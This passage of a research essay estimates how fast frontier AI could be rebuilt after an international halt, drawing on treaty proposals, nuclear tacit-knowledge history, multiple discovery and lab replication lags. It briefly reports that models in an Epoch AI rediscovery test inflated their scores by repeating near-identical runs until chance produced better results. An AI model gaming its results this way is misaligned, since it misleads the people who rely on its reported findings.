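The main answer to Davidson is to make the chips easy to destroy. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces could reach them. If the deal collapsed, Hamamoto explains, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy them first. The plan also favours progress through more chips rather than better algorithms, on the grounds that governments can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a published algorithm. Destroying the chips is a reasonable answer if both governments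 act within days and nobody has already moved a useful fraction of them. With 60 billion chips in the world, even 1 percent is 600 million, three times the entire 2029 stock.

The paper accepts that a different version of the plan could avoid the problem by limiting the supply of chips while letting methods improve. It suggests this version would also be easier to enforce. The contributor's guess of a 15- to 30-year delay was about a plan of this kind.

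MIRI's treaty faces a milder form of the same objection. Its chips would sit in monitored buildings, but a state could expel the inspectors and start training the same week. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that critics may find the breakout time too short, but they are optimistic about strong verification backed by governments willing to enforce the treaty. Gathering the chips in known places would make it easier for others to disable them, and the treaty's governing council could cap chip production so that no country built up a large reserve. These measures would not slow a rebuild by a state that takes back its own data centres, so the treaty relies on other governments to stop it.

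Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would lengthen the rebuild. Scher and colleagues write that a country might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years to restore the supply chain and train cutting-edge models again, if governments also destroyed the machines used to make chipmaking equipment and dispersed the teams who knew how to run them. Unlike Plan A's decade, both figures are estimates of rebuilding time, but neither comes with a calculation, and both assume that a country starts with almost nothing.

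One of Plan A's authors warned that destroying the world's data centres could make a covert project with 100,000 hidden chips the leading AI developer, whereas the same project would gain little in a world that still had them. By 2040 the project might have made its methods 10 to 100 times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. The commenter answered that two governments frightened enough to blow up their own factories would probably not attempt such a project, and that no one else could hide so many chips. If the commenter is wrong, the 10-to-20-year delay would apply only to the countries that had really given up their chips.

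## The view that know-how would fade

Some of the longest estimates of rebuilding time assume that governments would disband the engineering teams as well as dismantle their machines. The teams matter because part of any technology is tacit knowledge, which papers and code don't capture. If enough of it disappeared during a halt, a covert project could have the chips, the papers and the code and still struggle to use them. The argument comes from the study of nuclear weapons, where it concerns halts lasting decades, and it only partly applies to AI.

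### The case for "uninventing" the bomb

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his co-author Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons could partly be "uninvented", and MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) includes the argument. Drawings, equations and computer programs survive in archives whether or not anyone uses them. Skill passes between people who work together, and is lost when nobody is left to learn it. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that if no one designed or built a nuclear weapon for about two generations, a later team would have to reinvent much of the technology because it could not just copy what remained. They see no reason relearning a lost skill should be easier than learning it the first time.

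Part of their evidence is that the first bomb designers badly underestimated the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical, such as casting high explosives without cracks or bubbles and setting off all the charges at almost the same instant.

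MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer programs left out major pieces of physics, and that a prediction within 25 percent of a bomb's actual power was "pretty good". Designers relied on their judgement to fill the gap. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and in the late 1980s the United States had only fifty to seventy good ones. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up.

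Many of these people opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to stress skills that only testing could maintain. But designers who favoured a ban didn't deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

The third kind of evidence is how long later countries took. The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi.

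| Country | Programme began | First atomic bomb | Years taken | First hydrogen bomb | Further years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 1967 | 3 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | | |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | | |

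Every later country took longer than the United States, although each knew that a bomb was possible and had more published physics to work from. But they also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and most had less money and urgency than the wartime American project. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that these dates can't show how long the design work alone would take. The pattern reverses in the hydrogen bomb column, where three of the four later countries took less time than the United States. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge matters most for the first bomb.

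### Copying a design that already worked

The Soviet Union tested a bomb only four years after the United States, which seems to count strongly against this view. Its scientists set out to copy the American plutonium bomb, using a detailed description from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for them at Los Alamos. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, first asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He said the stolen information did not greatly reduce the number of experiments, because the team had to repeat all the American calculations and tests. The information mainly gave them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

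Even if the Soviet team had spent all four years relearning skills, a ban that relied on lost know-how would have delayed a determined great power by only four years. Much of that time went into building a nuclear industry from scratch, so the missing skills probably accounted for less of the delay.

Britain's experience fits the argument better. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some helped write a manual from memory, hoping to spare Britain the same work. In 1944, planners expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The team never found a way to cast the explosive charges in exactly the right shape and filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Pakistan later needed several years to master a proven design that, according to American officials, it had received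 from China.

Harry Collins's 1974 study of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, avoids the complication of plutonium because the laboratories he followed could buy the parts. They also had trained physicists, and the design was in the open literature. None of them got a laser working from written sources alone. The ones that succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had already built one. Advice from people who understood the design but had never made it work was not enough. Collins was interested in how people passed on the skill, so the study gives no general figure for the delay when they didn't pass it on.

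### A material the United States forgot how to make

Fogbank is the code name for a classified material in the W76, an American warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Government plants made it in the 1980s and then stopped. In March 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts* quotes the finding.

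In 2000 the agency decided to start making Fogbank again, according to a Los Alamos article summarised in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the agency announced it had been producing the material successfully since spring 2008. The government therefore took about eight years to recover a process it had used within the previous twenty years.

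Relearning alone does not account for those eight years. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* draws the opposite lesson from the episode, that Fogbank could be made again as soon as managers gave it some emphasis. The first refurbished warhead was only a year late, and the Arms Control Association attributes that delay partly to an unrealistic timetable, disputes over safety procedures and poor management.

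According to the Los Alamos article, an impurity in the original ingredients was essential, and the modern process removed it. The original workers hadn't known they depended on it, so rehiring them or having better records of the process as they understood it might not have helped.

### Governments can pay to keep a skill alive

The know-how for making Fogbank lapsed because nobody was trying to preserve it. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that disarmed powers would take much more care to preserve theirs. He expected a dozen or so countries to have "hair-trigger mobilization plans" for rebuilding their weapons, and to practice them in drills. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs. Schelling thought India, which had already built some, might need a few weeks or less to build them again, depending on how ready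 it kept its people and supplies.

Schelling's estimate of a few weeks is based on the assumption that the experts are on call and the plutonium is within reach, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi assume that nobody has practised for decades. Disarmament could lead to either situation, depending on whether it breaks up the teams or lets governments keep them in reserve. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions. An AI ban that collected chips but left a state's best engineers together in one defence laboratory would be closer to the situation Schelling assumes.

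Paying for a reserve doesn't preserve all know-how. After the United States stopped nuclear testing, it gave its laboratories powerful supercomputers and let them continue experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. This helped them train a new generation of weapons scientists, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. But in 2005 the head of the weapons agency said that the people still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to fielding would fit in one bus, according to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*.

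A violator may also need less skill if a crude version will do. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from public sources. They succeeded, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. But they never had to build it, and experienced bomb designers worked out the results of any tests they wanted to run. The experiment is good evidence that outsiders could design a bomb, but not that they could build one.

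### How much of AI's craft is in the files

AI developers record far more of their know-how than bomb-makers could. One weapons expert quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi said that documentation had never been exact enough to ensure replication, since no two batches of material are quite the same. In AI, the training code is an exact set of instructions. Anyone with the code, the data and suitable chips can run it again, and the logs record how the original run behaved at each stage. Copied files would even preserve a quirk that made the recipe work without anyone noticing, as an impurity did for Fogbank.

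But developers keep many of the most valuable files secret, so a project might not have them. After ten years without frontier development, any code it did have might be written for chips nobody still makes and depend on software nobody maintains. Adapting it would take people who understood why it worked. Iraq similarly bought computer programs and specialised equipment for its bomb project before 1991 but lacked the skilled staff to make full use of them.

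Judgement about large training runs is the skill that files are least likely to capture. Many people learn from small experiments because they are cheap, but frontier runs are so expensive that few people can have had much practice at deciding whether a result from a small test will hold at full size, or whether to stop a run that is going badly. Weapons designers learned from nuclear tests, which were also scarce because they were expensive. But nobody seems to have interviewed AI developers about this in the way MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed weapons designers, so any estimate of how many people have this judgement, or how long it takes to acquire, is a guess.

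In 1958 the United States began a voluntary pause in nuclear testing that lasted three years. Older staff at the weapons laboratories told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to trust their computer programs more during the pause, especially after some senior colleagues left. A later test showed that staff had badly underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. AI teams limited to small experiments could become overconfident in the same way, because nobody could check their predictions about large runs.

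How much judgement survives a halt depends on what the ban still permits. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that people can learn some of the skills of bomb-making in the civilian nuclear power industry. The equivalent for AI is training models that the ban allows. Under Plan A, companies would soon go back to training large models, so the skills would hardly fade. MIRI's draft would let engineers stay in practice only with small models and approved methods. If AI resembles the hydrogen bomb, that might be enough practice to rebuild what was banned, because people who could still train a modest model would find the remaining steps easier than the first.

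### AI models as a store of skill

AI models blur the line between tacit and stored knowledge, because a model can have a skill that nobody knows how to write down, yet anyone who has its weights can copy that skill by copying them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) expect AI to weaken the barrier that tacit knowledge poses to new nuclear powers, because models may be able to guide inexperienced staff through the work. If models could do the same for AI development, a halt that left them running would preserve much of the know-how no matter how many engineers retired.

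*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of that craft, the ability to choose experiments and interpret the results. It tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight AI research problems, with at least two experts per problem. The models and experts proposed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and each attempt had a budget of 40 hours on a single H100. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts.

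The researchers also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, a skill close to what the weapons designers meant by a feel for what will work. Setting aside error due to chance, the models' predictions already have about half the error of a naive forecast that each experiment will score the same as the one before.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts didn't produce any new components either. This lack of new components would be a serious weakness in a project trying to advance past the old frontier, but it matters much less for a rebuild, which mostly requires tuning and combining existing methods.

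TasteVal doesn't test the kind of judgement that seems most likely to fade. Every problem fits on one chip and gives a quick, clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much their results varied by chance, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Mistaking luck for an improvement could waste months in a frontier run.

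*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended test. The researchers gave each of two agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of an unpublished paper, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The original authors then graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had given up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When the researchers repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways. The test covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers.

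These results conflict less than they appear to. Opus 4.8 was a weaker model, with an efficiency of 0.84 times the best expert's on TasteVal. The tasks also differed. TasteVal supplied a score to improve, while Kirgis and colleagues left the agents to decide what would count as a good answer. A rebuild falls between these two kinds of task. The violator knows what capability it wants and can measure it with old tests, but when a large run fails, it has to work out why, and it has to judge without a score when to abandon an approach.

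The efficiency of the best models on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so models that survived a halt in 2028 would probably preserve much more research skill than those from 2026. The retirement of human experts would then delay a rebuild less.

### How the loss would grow during a halt

The number of experienced people would fall gradually, but the effect on a covert project could be sudden. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 people know how to manage a frontier training run when a halt begins, that 5 percent of them retire, die or lose touch with the field each year, and that a covert project could recruit one in twenty of the rest.

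| Years since the halt began | Experienced people left | People the project could recruit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| 10 | 599 | 30 |
| 20 | 358 | 18 |
| 30 | 215 | 11 |
| 40 | 129 | 6 |

If the project needs ten such people, it can find them for about 31 years before it has to train its own. If 10 percent leave each year, it has to do so after 15 years. Know-how would start to fade sooner, because the people who remained would be out of practice.

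So fading know-how should delay a rebuild very little in the first few years of a ban, when most of a team could return to work. After ten or twenty years, a project might run into gaps like those that held up Fogbank. After two generations, it could depend almost entirely on what the files and surviving models had preserved. Know-how would fade faster under a ban that deleted frontier models and kept engineers from practising than under one that preserved the models or let engineers keep practising.

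Know-how would fade too slowly to offset other changes early in a halt. In Gan's model, two years of growth in the supply of chips more than halve a follower's catch-up time, and two years of lost practice are unlikely to add that much time back. The loss of skill would matter more under a ban that also froze the supply of chips and held back new methods, because more chips and better methods would reduce the skill a later project needs to get the same result.

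Nobody has measured these rates for AI. No frontier developer has stopped training models for long enough to forget how, and neither TasteVal nor the study by Kirgis and colleagues involved a large training run. Researchers could test this more directly by giving the complete files of an old training run to capable engineers who had never trained a large model, and timing how long they took to repeat it with and without help from an AI.

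## Whether forbidden methods would be found again independently

A covert project can read any method that researchers published before the halt. It would have to rediscover the methods that developers kept secret, and it may need new ones to pass the old frontier. For both secret and new methods, the delay depends on how readily separate groups arrive at the same idea, which sociologists and historians have studied for a century as "multiple discovery".

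### How often people find the same thing separately

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made at roughly the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor. In two well-known examples, Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each invented the jet engine in the 1930s, as Brian Potter recounts in an essay excerpted by (Roughly) Daily.

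Robert Merton, also a sociologist, went further in 1961, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*) and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. He argued that most of these would have been multiples, but scientists usually stop working on a discovery when they hear that a rival has published it. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments and notes that scientists' anxiety about priority supports it. The argument is also hard to test, because it allows almost any single discovery to count as a multiple that was cut short.

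The idea that different people make the same discovery independently was itself reached independently more than once. Merton (1963) pointed out that historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all drawn attention to multiple discoveries over the previous century and a half.

The time between independent discoveries matters more for a ban than the number of discoverers. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber closely examined 264 cases of multiple independent discovery. In about 20 percent of them the discoveries came within a year of each other, and in another 18 percent within two years. In 34 percent they were ten years or more apart, even though no law prohibited the research. Many of these long gaps probably come from centuries when news travelled slowly and a second discoverer could stay ignorant of the first.

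Mark Lemley, a law professor, used the argument to criticize patent law in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). He reviewed the histories of famous inventions, along with earlier surveys covering hundreds of technologies, and concluded that two or more independent teams had produced almost all of them at nearly the same time. He argued that patent law therefore rewards one inventor for something the public would probably have got anyway. The paper reviews known cases, so it can't show how common this is among inventions in general.

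### Problems with the lists

Lists of multiples (inventions or discoveries made independently by more than one person) start from inventions that became famous. Many people often wanted these inventions and were already working on them, so they should have more inventors than average. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) describes critics who add that some cases fit the pattern much better than others, and that the theory doesn't explain discoveries made only once.

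Different inventions can also look the same when they are described loosely. Lemley himself says that Thomas Edison found a bamboo filament that worked better in a light bulb others had developed. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, but Kilby's design needed wires attached by hand, and only Noyce's could be mass-produced. A covert project might likewise rediscover a method in outline but still lack the version that works on thousands of chips.

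Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each weight during training, is a standard example of independent discovery in AI. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general mathematics in 1970. Paul Werbos had applied it to neural networks by 1982, David Parker and Yann LeCun each reached a version around 1985, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. Someone could count this as one discovery made five times or as several related ones. Either way, sixteen years passed between Linnainmaa's publication and the method's wide use in AI.

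Many supposedly independent discoverers had heard something about the earlier work. Ogburn and Thomas included Galileo among the claimants to the telescope, but he built his in 1609 after hearing reports of one in the Netherlands. A case like his is better evidence that it helps to know something can be done than that people would discover it independently.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, identifies more than a thousand races in which two teams solved the structure of the same protein. The cases come from the Protein Data Bank, an archive that keeps the structures biologists deposit confidential until their release. In each race, the second team deposited its structure before the first team's became public, so it hadn't copied the released result. The losing teams were only slightly less likely to publish, and their papers received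 about 20 percent fewer citations. But these teams knew which protein they were after and mostly used standard techniques, so their work is more like rebuilding a known capability than finding a new kind of AI.

In *Idea Twins* (2020), Michaël Bikard found pairs differently, by looking for papers published close together that later authors habitually cite side by side, as though for a single finding. He collected them to compare what happens to the same idea in different settings, and they don't show what fraction of all discoveries have a twin.

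Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as multiples when each had independently displaced the same older work, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. They found that breakthroughs do tend to come in multiples, as Merton thought. Papers pass this test if they served the same purpose for later researchers, so two quite different training methods could count as multiples. This is arguably the right test for a ban, because a covert project only needs a method that works as well as the one frontier developers used before the ban.

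### Discoveries that somebody kept secret

The closest historical parallels to a ban are results that one person found and nobody else could read. *Classics in Historiography of Science* mentions Henry Cavendish, a British scientist who left unpublished many discoveries that others later made again. In a modern case, British government cryptographers invented two of the main methods of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, and the government kept their work classified until 1997.

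| Secret discovery | Public rediscovery | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Force between electric charges (Cavendish, about 1773) | Coulomb, 1785 | 12 years |
| Relation of current to voltage (Cavendish, 1781) | Ohm, 1827 | 46 years |
| RSA encryption (Cocks, 1973) | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange (Williamson, 1974) | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

The cryptographic cases are more worrying for a ban, because small groups of academics rediscovered the secret methods with little equipment and without knowing that anyone had succeeded. But the known cases are skewed towards rediscovery, since a secret that nobody has rediscovered may still be a secret. Cryptography is also mostly mathematics, which needs no data centre, whereas many training methods need large tests.

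### Discovery as a matter of chance

When several people independently make the same discovery, it may not have been inevitable. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price showed that chance could produce much the same pattern. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some of the men would reach for the same apple, and some apples would go untouched.

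The mathematics is the Poisson distribution. Suppose *N* researchers each have a small chance *p* of making a particular discovery in some period. The average number of discoverers is *λ* = *Np*. The chance that all of them miss it is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is very close to e^(−*λ*), and the chance that exactly *k* of them make it is

P(*k*) = *λ*^*k* e^(−*λ*) / *k*!

When *λ* is 1, researchers make about 63 percent of the possible discoveries and miss 37 percent. They make 26 percent of the possible discoveries more than once, which is 42 percent of the ones they make. So even if a large share of known discoveries are multiples, a third or more of the possible ones could have been missed.

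Price compared the model with the multiples Merton had collected:

| Number of discoverers | Expected per 1,000 possible discoveries (*λ* = 1) | Merton's 264 multiples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | – |
| 1 | 368 | – |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The totals match only because the example uses a convenient number of apples, a thousand. The real test is how fast the numbers fall as the number of discoverers rises, and the fit is good up to four discoverers. The psychologist Dean Simonton later fitted the same distribution to a list of 579 multiples and got an average slightly below one.

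However, the good fit does not test the top row, the number of apples nobody picks. If another thousand apples hung out of everyone's reach, the counts of doubles and triples would be the same, but the share of apples picked would be 32 percent instead of 63. The designers of a ban would most like to know how many possible discoveries nobody makes, and they cannot work that out from any list of multiples.

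The model can illustrate what happens when most researchers stop. Suppose a ban cuts effort on a method with *λ* = 1 to 5 percent of its previous level, which is within Scher's speculative range of 1 to 10 percent. If *λ* is proportional to effort, it falls to 0.05, and the chance that anyone finds the method in a given period falls from 63 percent to about 5 percent. The last column instead assumes that *λ* is proportional to the square root of effort.

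| Effort remaining | Chance within 1 period | Within 5 periods | Within 10 periods | Within 10 periods, square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 96% |
| 5% | 5% | 22% | 39% | 89% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |

A "period" here is roughly the time during which a second researcher could make the same discovery without having heard of the first one. In today's AI research, that might be a year or less. With one-year periods and 5 percent of the effort, the average wait for a given method would be 20 years under the proportional rule and about four and a half years under the square-root rule. Nobody knows which rule is more accurate for AI, so the model can't establish whether restricting research would delay rediscovery by decades or only a few years.

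### Why a covert team could beat these odds

Price's model assumes that researchers choose problems at random, but a covert team can put everyone on one problem. Suppose the field used to divide its effort evenly among twenty problems. A team with 5 percent of that effort could give one problem as much effort as the whole field once did, which would bring the team's chance of success in the first period back to 63 percent.

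The difference grows when a project needs several methods. Suppose it needs five, and scattered researchers find each one at a rate of 5 percent per period. A team that waits for them will have all five after about 46 periods on average, while a team that concentrates fully on one method at a time will need about five periods.

The team has to know which problems to choose, though. If it is trying to rediscover a secret method that a frontier developer used before the halt, it has a fair idea, because it knows what the finished model could do. DeepSeek had that kind of guidance when it matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1. A team trying to surpass the old frontier doesn't know which of its twenty problems has a solution, and if it concentrates on the wrong one, it finds nothing.

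Discoveries also differ in difficulty, which Price's simplest model leaves out. Merton's list has eleven discoveries with six or more discoverers, while the model predicts about one, and Li and colleagues found a similar long tail in their much larger collection. Suppose half of all possible methods are easy, with *λ* = 1.9, and half are hard, with *λ* = 0.1, keeping the average at 1. After ten periods at 5 percent effort, someone has found 61 percent of the easy methods but only 5 percent of the hard ones. A research ban would therefore do less to hold back the obvious next steps, which several laboratories were probably about to take anyway, than ideas that few people were close to. Those harder ideas are also the ones that might let a project manage with far fewer chips.

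### Two refutations of the same hypothesis

AI models now make discoveries too, and in October 2026 two of them produced a multiple. The problem concerned 3-SAT, in which one is given a logical formula made of many three-part conditions and has to decide whether any assignment of true and false to its variables satisfies them all. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* assignments to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. An OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a much smaller factor, is

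2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

OpenAI's paper is dated 25 October. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations on 26 October, according to Voss's *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (2026), and Computational Complexity puts Anthropic's release after OpenAI's. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), however, Anthropic dates its model's discovery of the core algorithm to 16 October and reports that no human contributed to it. If that date is right, the model can't have taken the idea from OpenAI's paper.

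Even so, the two discoveries were less independent than results from two isolated laboratories. Both companies train their models on much of the same public literature, including what researchers had learned in 27 years of work on the hypothesis, and both chose the same famous problem. The shared-sources objection therefore applies more strongly here than in most of the historical cases.

No refutation appeared for 27 years, and then two arrived within days of each other, probably because both companies had recently built models good enough at mathematics to find one. So if a halt left such models running, the number of human researchers still at work would be a poor guide to the chance of rediscovery.

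But a mathematical proof needs no experiments and can be checked by a program, whereas a training method is useful only if it works on real hardware at an affordable cost. The refutations are far from practical in that sense. According to Voss, Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every possibility only when a problem has more than 10^10000 variables. Still, other people improved on the proofs quickly once they could read them. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler versions by 28 October, and Cook (2026) reported a more elementary one a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

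### Whether AI can reinvent a training method

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has directly tested rediscovery in AI research. It chose a recent method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Any method that improved results as much as SDPO would count as a success.

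*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. A summary with the same title (Owen and Bye, 2026) explains that Sol's figure would be 35 percent on a generous reading, but it falls to 15 percent when the methods are compared after similar amounts of time, because Sol's method made training much slower. Even that small gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method made no real difference.

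When they got stuck, both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A covert project that relied on such models would need experienced people to check every claimed improvement.

The follow-up tests are more informative about a rebuild, because a violator would often already know the method. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out later, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the best score of any model by partly reconstructing SDPO from memory, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. The researchers also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original, which Owen and Bye take as a sign that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck,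 as well as having them. The laser builders Collins studied had the same trouble with written instructions.

The percentages come from a handful of attempts at one method, so they could easily have come out differently. They are consistent with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues saw when agents had to answer open-ended research questions. AI does better when a task has a clear score. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made a piece of software used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, more than 15 percent faster than the best human version. The engineers who had set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". The system had arrived at roughly the approach the experts already favoured, and a rebuild would mostly need this kind of rediscovery.

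The Epoch test also used little compute. If its chips were H100s, a group with 16 of them, the number MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, could repeat one model's attempt in about eight days, or 47 times in a year. The draft would make that research illegal, but its limit on chips wouldn't prevent it. Current models would probably fail in most of those attempts, but better ones might not.

Astra's result suggests that withdrawing a paper or forbidding people to teach a method does little if widely used models have memorised it. A covert project with access to one of those models could ask for the method and would then only have to get it to run.

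## How long rivals have taken to match frontier models

AI companies have been matching each other's models for years, and their record is the closest thing to data on how long a secret rebuild might take, although they worked without a ban and mostly in the open. Since 2023, the best open-weight models have usually trailed the frontier by three to ten months, depending on who measures and which tests they use. Individual cases vary more. Rivals took about a year to match GPT-4, while OpenAI took sixteen days to match most of what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do.

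### How to measure a lag

A follower's replication lag is the number of months between the leader's first release of a model that scored at least as well as the follower's newest model and the release of that newest model. The table shows this lag for four Chinese models, using release dates and scores from Epoch AI. The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one number. Three of the models were open-weight from the start, and Moonshot announced that it would publish the weights of the fourth, Kimi K3, at the end of July.

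| Follower | Released | Score | Points behind the best model that day | When the leader first scored as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 124.6 | 3.0 | 14 March 2023 (GPT-4) | 14 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 17 December 2024 (o1) | 1 month |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 18 November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 5 March 2026 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 4 months |

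DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-R1 trailed the best model by the same number of points, but V2 was 14 months behind and R1 was one month behind. The lags differ because the best score had risen slowly before V2 and quickly before R1. In the 13 months after GPT-4 came out, the best score rose by only 1.4 points, so V2, which scored slightly below GPT-4, was more than a year behind. R1 came out five weeks after OpenAI's o1 had raised the best score by six points at once, and it scored between the previous best and o1.

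Frontier models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, came out. Models without this kind of reasoning had gained 6 points a year. At that earlier pace, a four-month lag meant a gap of about two points, and it now means a gap of nearly five. A follower can therefore stay the same number of months behind for years and still fall further behind in ability. The gap in time matters most to inspectors, while the gap in score matters most for judging what a rival could do with its lead.

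The estimated lag also depends on where the count starts. R1 scored higher than o1-preview, which was then four months old, but lower than o1. Open models therefore took four months to pass o1-preview, and this is the figure most people quote. Counting instead from when the frontier moved beyond R1's level gives a lag of one month.

A lag also grows every day until the follower releases a better model. The seven-month lag for GLM-5.2 and the four-month lag for Kimi K3 were measured only a month apart, so a single measurement is weak evidence of a trend.

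### From GPT-2 to o1

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version because it feared misuse. In August, two Brown University researchers published a copy they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November. Withholding the weights had delayed this two-person team, which could read a description of the method, by about six months.

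GPT-3 was much more expensive to copy. OpenAI described it in May 2020 but kept the weights private. DeepMind had trained a larger model, Gopher, by the end of that year but didn't publish the results until December 2021. Meta gave researchers the weights of a model of GPT-3's size in May 2022. The lag was seven months for a trained model, eighteen months for a published one and two years for one that outsiders could run. In 2022 Ben Cottier traced who had replicated GPT-3 and how. He concluded that limited access to computing power had held followers back the most, followed by a shortage of engineering expertise.

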